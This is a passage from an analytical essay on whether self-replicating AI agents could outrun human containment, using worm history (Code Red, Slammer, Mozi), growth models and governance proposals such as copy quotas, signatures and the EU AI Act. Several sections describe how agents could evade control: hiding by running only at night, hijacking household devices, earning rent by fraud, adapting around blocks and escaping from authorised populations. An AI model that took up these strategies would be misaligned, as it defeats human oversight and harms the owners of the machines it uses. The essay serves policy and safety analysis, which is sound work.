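Selection could be strong if the differences were as large as those in Anthropic's results. Suppose one lineage's notes give it a success rate of 84%, another's give it 61%, and the two are otherwise identical. The first lineage would leave 38% more copies per generation and grow from one in a million to 99% of the population in about 58 generations. A variant with a 5% advantage would need more than six times as many. At 28 to 51 hours per generation, 58 generations would take two to four months.

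In people's homes, going unnoticed might matter more than skill at setting up new copies. If a copy slows down the television, the owner may unplug the box, while a copy that runs only at night could stay for months and keep spreading. If new copies inherited that habit, the population would become harder to find even if none of the copies had planned to hide.

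## Could a copying population outrun the people containing it?

A copy hidden on a television box matters little if the owner unplugs the box before the copy replicates, but much more if it has already made ten others. Under reading (c), a population crosses a threshold once it copies itself faster than people can respond.

### Response time and doubling time

Let T be the response time, from the first copy to the moment when people start removing copies, and let Td be the doubling time. If there are enough machines, one copy becomes

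2^(T/Td) copies

before anyone acts. With a response time of seven days, a population that doubles daily reaches 128 copies, few enough for a small team to track down. A population that doubles hourly has time for 168 doublings, far more than it can use. It fills a million machines in 20 hours and a billion in 30. Even under the logistic law, which slows the last stretch, it takes about 37 hours to reach 99% of a billion machines. The response would start more than five days after the growth had ended.

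Once people do start removing copies, the outcome depends on how many new copies each one starts before it disappears. If copies last for an average time L, that number is

L / (1.44 · Td)

Multiplying the doubling time by 1.44, which is 1/ln 2, gives the average time a copy takes to start another. Dividing a copy's average lifetime by that time gives the number of copies it starts. The population grows if this number is above one and shrinks if it is below one. When a population doubles hourly and its copies last a day, each copy starts nearly 17 others. To reverse the growth, people would have to remove the average copy within 87 minutes or block 94% of attempts to copy.

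A population that copies itself slowly can still outgrow the people containing it if nobody notices it. One that doubles every two weeks and stays hidden for six months reaches about 8,000 copies, 64 times as many as the population that doubled daily had after a week.

### Code Red and Slammer

Computer worms let researchers measure this race on real networks. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 computers that the Code Red worm infected in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had published a fix for three weeks earlier. Each infected computer tried about 11 random internet addresses a second. At the peak, the worm infected 2,000 new machines a minute.

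An earlier version of the worm, released a week before, had spread slowly. All its copies tried the same list of addresses in the same order, so they mostly reached machines that already had the worm or were immune to it. The version of 19 July gave each copy its own random list and was otherwise the same. This variant had an enormous advantage, but the worm could not rewrite itself, so a programmer almost certainly made the change.

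Code Red was running short of uninfected machines when it stopped spreading at midnight. Every copy was programmed to switch on that date to attacking the White House website, then to resume spreading on 1 August. It infected about 275,000 machines by the end of that day. Owners had been slow to install the fix despite heavy news coverage between the outbreaks, and the share of repaired machines rose from 32% to 64% only after the second one.

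Slammer, which struck in January 2003, spread much faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts its doubling time at 8.5 seconds, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red. At that rate, the worm would go from one machine to 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer before sending its four kilobytes of code. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single message, so an infected machine could send it to one address after another without waiting for replies.

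Network capacity limited Slammer's growth. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the worm reached its full rate of 55 million infection attempts a second in about three minutes, after which its own traffic clogged the connections it needed. It still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals.

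Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the type of message that carried Slammer, which was quick by human standards. But an hour is more than 420 of Slammer's doubling times, and nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. The blocking relieved the networks but did not reduce the number of infections. Slammer therefore crossed the threshold in reading (c) without evolving. It only had to be small and exploit a flaw that thousands of owners had left unrepaired for six months.

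Both worms took years to fade. According to IT World Canada's *Nimda, Code Red still crawling, threatening the Net*, Code Red was still infecting new machines daily in 2002. Ullrich's *Take Back Wednesday?* (2016) reported that the number of addresses probing for Slammer's target each day had fallen from 20,000 to 30,000 in 2003 and 2004 to about 50. For APNIC's *Slammer* (2023), the network researcher John Kristoff watched about 300 systems for several weeks and found no trace of the worm, although some networks were still blocking it. A contributor to the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2026) also considered Slammer dead and doubted that Code Red was still around.

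### How quickly would people have had to act?

In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines. Each infected machine tried to infect others ten times a second. A random attempt had a 360,000 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting a vulnerable machine, so a copy took about 20 minutes on average to start another.

The researchers compared two defences. In the first, every machine refused all messages from addresses known to be infected. This kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines only if each address was blocked within 20 minutes of infection, before the average copy had infected another machine. In the second, every machine refused messages containing the worm's code. This worked with a delay of up to two hours, because a single description of the code was enough to block every copy.

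Faster worms left proportionally less time to respond. At 100 attempts a second, blocking addresses had to take effect within three minutes to hold the worm to 10% of machines, while blocking the code had to take effect within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, blocking the code had to take effect within two minutes. Moore and colleagues doubted that people could routinely intervene in less than a day.

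These limits assume that every machine takes part in the defence. The researchers also tested a version in which only the 100 largest internet providers, covering about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines, blocked the worm's code. A worm making 100 attempts a second still reached at least 18% of vulnerable machines in a day, even when the providers reacted in under a second. Blocking slowed the copying but removed no copies, so infected machines kept sending the worm until enough attempts got through on the unblocked routes.

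Blocking the code gives defenders more time to respond, but it works only while the copies are alike. If a worm changed its code in every copy, defenders would need a new description for each one and would again face the 20-minute limit. AI agents that rewrite their own instructions might cause this problem without trying to. Their weights are harder to disguise because they are so large.

### What incomplete removal leaves behind

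Boudry quotes a warning from Müller and colleagues that any control of evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to get around it. Their model is antibiotic resistance. If a few bacteria in an infection carry a gene that protects them from a drug, the drug kills their competitors and leaves the space and food to the resistant ones, so the next infection starts with more resistant bacteria.

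Suppose one copy in 10,000 has an inherited trait that helps it hide. A security sweep removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of those with the trait, and the survivors then multiply until they fill the machines again. Each sweep multiplies the ratio of copies with the trait to ordinary copies by 50. The trait's share of the population rises from 0.01% to 0.5% after one sweep, 20% after two and 93% after three. A variant with a 5% advantage per generation would need about 240 generations to make the same gain. A sweep that removed 99.9% of ordinary copies would select more strongly for the trait, and copies with it would make up most of the population after two sweeps.

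Removal favours copies that evade it only if copies differ in how well they evade it, their own copies inherit the difference, and the survivors have time to multiply before the next sweep. Lenski's team discards 99% of its bacteria every day, but at random, so no variant benefits from being harder to discard.

Slammer met only one of these conditions, having time to multiply. Its copies all ran the same code, so the ones that lasted were those on machines whose owners did nothing. The same neglect seems to explain the survival of Mozi, a network of hijacked routers, video recorders and other household devices that appeared in 2019. In late 2023 someone, possibly its makers or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that removed Mozi from infected devices. Nearly two years later, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still found about 12,500 infected devices a day, within the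 range of 10,000 to 20,000 that other researchers had measured in 2019. No one was maintaining Mozi any longer, and it was still using the same old security flaws. If the population is stable, each infected device infects about one other before someone cleans it or switches it off.

Mohammed and colleagues also found five variants of the Mozi program in circulation. The existence of variants alone doesn't show that removal selected for evasion, since all five may have survived removal equally well.

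A quick response limits the number of copies, which also lowers the risk that one of them is resistant. If one copy in 10,000 can evade a sweep, a population of 128 has only about a 1.3% chance of containing such a copy, while a population of a million probably contains about a hundred. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once because a bacterium is unlikely to resist them all, and defenders could likewise combine independent methods of detection. If each of two methods misses one copy in 10,000, only one in 100 million should evade both. But some tricks, such as running only at night, might defeat several methods.

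### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR analysed a threat it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents multiply outside anyone's control. Its reasoning depended on whether the agents could earn an income, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown. More recent experiments and prices help show how each of these would affect whether the agents could multiply faster than people could contain them.

The need to earn rent could slow a population's growth far more than the time copying takes. Suppose a copy of Kimi K3 earns $2,000 a day, honestly or by fraud, and pays $1,300 of it in rent. Saving the remaining $700 a day, it can cover another copy's first day of rent after about 1.9 days, so the population doubles roughly every two days, even though the files take only 21 minutes to transfer. If the provider requires a month's rent in advance, saving up takes eight weeks. A copy that earns less than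 $1,300 a day can't pay its own rent, let alone another copy's.

An agent could avoid paying rent by taking over other people's machines. Tests by Palisade and Anthropic since METR's analysis suggest this is possible on poorly protected machines, though small devices are slow. The table shows how many copies there would be, starting from one, if nobody removed any and every attempt succeeded. The Kimi K3 row allows an hour to find and start each set of machines and ignores the cost. The last row uses Anthropic's shortest estimate for setting up a model on a new television box, which is 28 hours.

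| Population | Doubling time | After an hour | After a day | After a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | All vulnerable machines | All vulnerable machines | All vulnerable machines |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 3 | All vulnerable machines | All vulnerable machines |
| Kimi K3 in data centres | 81 minutes | 1 or 2 | About 225,000 | All suitable machines |
| A small model on television boxes | 28 hours | 1 | 1 or 2 | 64 |

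A response within a week could be fast enough to contain the television boxes, if someone noticed them. Kimi K3 would be about as hard to catch as Code Red if enough machines were available to run it, but 225,000 copies would occupy around half of the world's AI chips. In practice, it would come into conflict with the chips' owners long before it reached that number.

How easily a copy can be shut down also depends on who owns or provides the machine it runs on. Renting a machine usually requires an identity check, which models struggled with in UK AISI's tests. It also leaves payment records, and the provider can switch the machine off. Hijacked household devices leave fewer records, and each has a different owner, who may not know that anything is wrong. The number of machines spreading the Code Red worm rose at about eight in the morning and fell in the evening, as people switched their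 office computers on and off. Moore and colleagues suspected that these people didn't know their computers were running a web server.

### Is malware a good guide?

Boudry accepts that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate. He notes that after centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he expects a permanent arms race instead of a catastrophe, because that is what has happened with computer viruses. Some even change their own code to evade antivirus software, yet defenders catch up long before a virus reaches every computer.

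Slammer fits the outcome he describes, but for a different reason. The worm reached nearly all the machines it could before defenders caught up, and most of the world's computers escaped because they weren't running the vulnerable software. The damage was also limited because the worm carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious version, or one that attacked more widely used software, would probably have been far worse. Malware's record is therefore more reassuring about the variety and resilience of computer networks than about how fast people respond.

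AI agents need far more hardware than this malware. Even a 27-gigabyte model is nearly 70 million times as large as the message that carried Slammer. Based on hardware alone, malware should be harder to contain than AI agents.

An agent's ability to adapt, however, makes it harder to contain. When network operators blocked the Slammer worm's messages, its copies could not try another route. An agent that meets a block can look for a different flaw, steal a password or wait, and it can record what worked in notes that it passes on to its copies. It may also be able to tell existing copies, so that a trick spreads through the population without reproduction. This undermines the rule that resistance needs inherited differences and several generations. Defenders would face many attempts to get around each block, and one success could be enough to defeat it.

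Adaptation takes time, though, and while an agent works out what to do, it is running on a machine that someone may be watching. Fast copying also draws attention. Slammer's traffic jammed networks within minutes, and Moore and colleagues estimated that people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack if the worm had stopped transmitting after ten minutes. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm from August 2001, waited a day on each machine before spreading, so records from around the time symptoms began showed nothing unusual. An agent could choose between speed and concealment depending on how closely people were watching, whereas CodeRedII's author had to set the delay in advance.

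#### Parasites and their hosts

Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. A disease that kills its hosts quickly has fewer left to infect, so it spreads more slowly. An AI population that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would lose its machines if it harmed them too much.

Boudry's comparison with parasites supports only the conclusion that AI systems would not wipe out humanity. A parasite can do immense damage without destroying its host species, as the Black Death did when it killed at least a third of Europe's people. Harm to the host also limits a parasite only if it slows the parasite's own growth soon enough. A population of AI agents that lived by fraud could ruin many people without losing any of the machines it runs on.

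Boudry mentions an exception. Human hunters drove several large mammals to extinction near the end of the last ice age, and he says this happened because the animals were no match for a uniquely intelligent species with tools. People could invent a better spear within a lifetime and teach others to make it, while their prey had to rely largely on genetic change. Reading (c) describes this kind of mismatch in speed. Boudry answers that feral AI systems would have to compete with obedient ones, so people wouldn't be in the same position as those animals.

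### Does defence speed up as well?

If AI made both copying and the response ten times as fast, T/Td and the number of copies before anyone acted would stay the same. This gives some support to Boudry's proposal to use well-aligned AI systems to hunt down the others. The defending systems would have legal access to far more computing power, and owners could let them inspect the machines. Boudry thinks the population could win permanently only if it improved itself too quickly for anyone to respond, which he finds very implausible.

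But the slowest part of the response may depend on people rather than computation. Suppose a security fix takes two days to write and owners take five more to install it. If a defending AI writes the fix ten times as fast, the total falls from seven days to 5.2. If the copying population's doubling time also falls from a day to 12 hours, the population doubles 10.4 times during the response instead of seven, and a single copy becomes about 1,350 instead of 128. The fixes for Code Red and Slammer existed before the worms did, so writing them faster wouldn't have protected the machines whose owners hadn't installed them.

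Automatic blocking avoids this delay, but acting in seconds leaves no time to check for mistakes. Slammer used a channel that carried little other important traffic, so network operators could close it with little disruption, but Code Red arrived through the channel that carries ordinary web pages. Moore and colleagues warned that blocking a widely used service could do more harm than the worm itself. A population that hid among normal requests to AI companies would pose the same problem.

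Some defences don't depend on responding faster than a population can copy itself. In the summer of 2004, Microsoft released a Windows XP update that turned on a basic firewall by default, blocking many unrequested connections. APNIC credits the update's wide adoption with a dramatic fall in the number of Windows computers that attackers could take over remotely. Many worms couldn't infect a machine with that protection, however fast they spread.

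## Which limits on AI copying are proposed, and would they work?

Proposals for limiting AI evolution aim to protect against threats before they appear, as a firewall can protect a computer from worms that nobody has written yet. Most act on one of the conditions that evolution needs. Some restrict copying, some track or restrict what copies inherit, and some change which variants spread. Lo and Zhao focus on the pace of the whole process.

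### Permission to copy

Müller and colleagues want to "gate replication", so that an AI system couldn't freely start new copies of itself. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a person would have to approve deployments and any attempt by a system to host itself. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that control over reproduction must be centralised, "absolute and complete". KVAB's *AI wetenschappers en evolutionaire biologen waarschuwen voor autonome evolutie van AI* (2026), a statement from the Flemish academy to which Steels belongs, also calls for strict and complete human control but doesn't mention centralising it. These demands differ because if a thousand people each start a copy of a model they have downloaded, every copy is under human control without any central authority.

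Approving each copy separately would be impractical for a company whose agents start 10,000 helpers a day. The company could approve a quota instead, such as at most 500 copies at a time, all of which stop on Friday unless someone renews them. Copies would then stop if everyone forgot about them, whereas the Code Red and Slammer worms survived for years because owners of infected computers did nothing. But the program that enforces the quota has to run somewhere the agents can't change it.

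Müller and colleagues also propose a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, which Boudry endorses. The history of computer worms suggests that a ban would have limited effect. In 1990 an American jury convicted Robert Morris, who wrote the 1988 ARPA network worm, but other programmers later released Code Red and Slammer. A ban would probably deter companies, which have a lot to lose, more than criminals. It would also need to cover carelessness, because an agent may escape without anyone deciding to release it.

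### Records of descent

Müller and colleagues want developers to treat model variants as genetic material. Many variants are an ordinary model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Others are merges, which combine the weights of several models. Developers would record where adapters and merges came from and review them. Rana and Singh would also require records for instructions, memories, tools and the reward models that score answers during training.

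These records would help most after someone discovers a fault. If each variant gives rise to three others a month, a flawed adapter will have 255 descendants after four months. Complete records would let a developer list them all instead of testing every variant in use. Even good records may miss some inheritance, since a model can pick up a trait by training on another model's answers.

Rana and Singh also want agent variants to be "signed and revocable". A digital signature is a code that lets a machine check who approved a set of files and whether anyone has changed them since. An agent that rewrote any of its own code would need a new signature to run on a machine that checks for one. Signatures could therefore limit variation as well as copying, but they would not limit either on a hijacked television box that runs whatever it receives.

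### Changing which variants spread

Müller and colleagues would change selection by routinely testing systems for deception, so that deceptive variants lose out. Hendrycks proposes better objectives for AI agents, but argues that objectives can't select against all deception. He therefore also wants constraints on agents and inspection of their internal workings. Better inspection methods would be something like the genetic tests that animal breeders now use, though developers would still need to know which internal patterns to look for.

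Finally, Hendrycks proposes institutions that encourage cooperation. Suppose two companies each earn $10 million if both test their agents thoroughly. If only one skips the tests, it earns $12 million and the other earns $4 million. If both skip them, each earns $6 million. Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both earn more if both test than if both skip. A $3 million penalty for skipping would make testing the better choice in every case.

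The penalty works only if inspectors can tell whether a company has tested properly. It also has to apply to every serious competitor, which is difficult when they operate in different countries.

### Letting evaluation keep up

Lo and Zhao want independent evaluation to keep pace with development. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent every 4.2 hours, or 5.7 a day. An evaluator who needed a day for each agent would have a backlog of about 140 after a month.

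More evaluators could clear the backlog, or a regulator could allow developers to deploy only versions that have passed evaluation. Evaluation would then be part of the generation time, so agents in use could not evolve faster than the evaluators worked. Versions inside the laboratory could still change in the meantime, which is a serious gap if one of them can get out.

A regulator could also limit how many variants an agent tries. In the earlier example from Lo and Zhao's model, cutting the number from ten to one lowers the long-run rate of adaptation from 1.66 to 1.06. Even this strict cap would slow adaptation by only about a third, because the agent would still learn and pass on what it learned.

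### Rana and Singh's risk assessment

Before regulators can control any of this, they have to decide which systems need controlling. In July 2026 Rana and Singh proposed an "evolvability risk assessment", which would ask of each system, "Can this system become a lineage?" It would examine five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances
- whether changes to its memory, instructions, code or other parts persist and pass to later versions
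- whether it has ways of producing variants, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging
- whether rewards, market success, survival or evasion favour some variants over others
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other ways of acting in the world.

The table applies these to two experiments and to an invented office agent that keeps notes and starts helper agents for large jobs.

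| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Anthropic's eight devices | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts new instances | Yes, under the experiment's rules | Yes | Yes, on the company's account |
| Changes persist | Yes, in an archive of code | No | Yes, in shared notes |
| Produces variants | Yes | No | Yes, by revising the notes |
| Selection | Yes, by test score | No | Yes, staff keep the notes that work |
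| Access | Limited to the experiment | A simulated network | The web and company accounts |

The office agent has all five properties, while the agent that spread across Anthropic's simulated devices lacks three. Simply counting the properties would therefore flag many ordinary products and might miss a dangerous replicator. Rana and Singh don't explain how to score the properties or combine them.

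Their thresholds for release are more useful because they separate these cases better. A system could not acquire cloud computers by itself or deploy itself without supervision. It would have to run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, and independent software would log its riskier actions. Developers would have to specify shutdown tests in advance to check that the system still accepts correction in unfamiliar conditions. The office agent could pass if its helpers stayed within an approved account, but an agent that rented its own machines would fail.

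All of these are yes-or-no conditions. A regulator could also measure how many successors the average copy starts without human approval. If this number is above one, the population can grow on its own. Researchers could measure it in a sealed network, although the result would depend on how closely the test resembled a real network.

The timing of the assessment matters too. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its instructions, skills and memory during one continuous run. A check before release would examine that day's version, and the agent might be quite different a week later. Regulators would need to repeat the assessment after a set time or number of changes.

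No list of thresholds is likely to anticipate every route to escape. Müller and colleagues claim that before COVID-19, people already knew every conceivable route to a new animal disease. Boudry doubts this, and he expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AI systems would cause trouble. He is probably right that the details are hard to predict, but a rule against unsupervised self-deployment doesn't depend on predicting what the copies would do.

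### What the rules say now

*Recital 110*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes models "making copies of themselves" or training other models in its list of possible systemic risks. A recital explains the purpose of a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

The Act's articles create the duties, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies following the code must always assess: chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code lists self-replication as one way that loss of control could come about. A company that finds a risk too high must reduce it and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable. Neither the recital nor the code bans self-replication or limits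 the number of copies.

These duties apply to few companies. In *AI Act Documents*, people who drafted the code's safety chapter say they assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's attempts, may well fall below it. The Commission can also designate smaller models, but unless it does, the rules are least likely to cover the models that can run in the most places.

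Companies have their own frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI listed "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as a research category in its *Preparedness Framework*. Research categories cover capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracked categories. OpenAI develops tests for both kinds and studies how the harm might happen, but it sets levels at which safeguards must be in place only for tracked categories. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition doesn't mention copying, but a model that kept spreading outside the company's control would meet it.

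Anthropic and Google DeepMind once set thresholds for replication. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold with a checkpoint that led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models able to rent hardware and keep copies of themselves running on it, but the next version, from February 2025, left it out. Both companies made these decisions before the 2026 experiments by Palisade and Anthropic, which give much better reasons for treating replication as a capability to track.

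### Why limits on each copy may not limit the total

Rules that apply to one AI system at a time can fail when there are many systems. Ecologists see a similar problem in poor habitats, called sinks, where animals leave too few young to replace themselves. A sink's population can still persist, and even grow, if enough animals keep arriving from a better habitat, called the source.

An authorised population of AI agents could be a source for escapees. Let *A* be the number of authorised copies and *E* the number of escapees in generation *t*. A fraction ε of authorised copies each give rise to one escapee in the next generation, and each escapee leaves *m* successors on average. Then

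E(t + 1) = m·E(t) + ε·A(t)

Suppose the authorised population starts with one copy and doubles every generation, one copy in a million produces an escapee, and each escapee leaves half a successor on average. An escapee's lineage has less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting ten generations, and every lineage eventually dies out. Yet after 30 generations there are about a billion authorised copies and about 700 escapees. The number of escapees keeps doubling because the authorised population produces new ones faster than the old lineages die out.

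| Change to the example | Escapees after 30 generations |
|---|---|
| No change | 716 |
| Each escapee leaves a quarter of a successor | 614 |
| Escapees leave no successors | 537 |
| One copy in two million gives rise to an escapee | 358 |
| The authorised population stops growing after 20 generations | 2 |

Removing escaped copies faster makes little difference here, because most of them have only just escaped. Halving the escape rate halves their number. Capping the authorised population at about a million copies reduces that number the most, which is a strong argument for quotas on the total number of copies.

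Testing for such a low escape rate would be difficult. A developer would have to watch about three million copies and see no escapes to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a million. If 15 companies each had a population like this one, more than 10,000 copies would escape even though every company met the standard.

Escapees could also evolve. Suppose the authorised population stays at a billion, with about 2,100 escapees per generation. If one escapee in 10,000 acquires an inherited change that lets it leave more than one successor, such a copy will appear about every five generations. Most of these new lineages may still die out by chance, but one surviving lineage would be enough to start a population that no longer needs escapees from the authorised one. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) derives conditions for keeping such populations within limits and shows that two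 lineages that would each die out alone can grow if they help each other reproduce.

### Open weights and central control

Central control of copying requires someone who can enforce it. If that control has to be absolute, it has already failed for models with open weights. Moonshot, for example, can't recall Kimi K3 from the people who have downloaded it or make them ask permission before copying it. Those people can also delete the model's records of descent and train it to ignore its original restrictions.

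Chips are easier to control than model files. Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and they could refuse to run agents that lack a valid signature, an identified owner and a quota. That would cover much of the hardware that can run the largest models, whether or not the models' weights are public. It wouldn't cover a small model running on laptops or hijacked devices.

Governments could ban developers from publishing the weights of future models above a certain level of ability. This would keep the most capable systems out of unregulated hands for longer, but people could still keep and improve the models that are already public. The ban would also make it harder for outside researchers to run studies of how models replicate, like the experiments with Qwen models.

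### How much precaution?

Müller and colleagues base their case for acting now on the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. They go further and argue that, when the possibilities include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

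Boudry objects that the precautionary principle gives too little weight to the harm of doing without a new technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from air pollution, and for delays to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Countries also suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots, although the disease caused far more of them. He still accepts that AI may need regulation, and mentions the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for severe and irreversible risks.

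His objection is strongest against the worst-case rule, because the Rio Declaration requires measures to be cost-effective. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending up to $10 billion on a measure that removes a one-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, while the worst-case rule sets no such limit. But cost-benefit analysis needs a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for feral AI. If the chance were one in a million, the same measure would be worth only $10 million.

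Boudry also questions whether AI experts are the right people to judge, because predicting what an AI system would pursue takes knowledge of biology and psychology as well as engineering. That is a reasonable complaint about some forecasts, but it doesn't fit well here, since two of the three researchers he is answering are evolutionary biologists.

The two sides also worry about different disasters. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage but which people can still contain at a cost, from "strict" loss of control, which ends in human extinction. The permanent arms race that Boudry expects would be closer to the bounded kind, while Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could replace or dominate humans. Sunstein's principle would clearly apply to extinction, but whether it applied to an arms race would depend on how much irreversible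 damage the race did.

This disagreement hardly matters for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Both sides support the ban, and even a small chance of disaster justifies it because people would lose very little by doing without such agents. They would lose far more under absolute central control, which would mean giving up open weights and the research, competition and privacy that they make possible. Quotas and signatures on rented machines would require giving up much less, and the case for them doesn't depend on assuming the worst.
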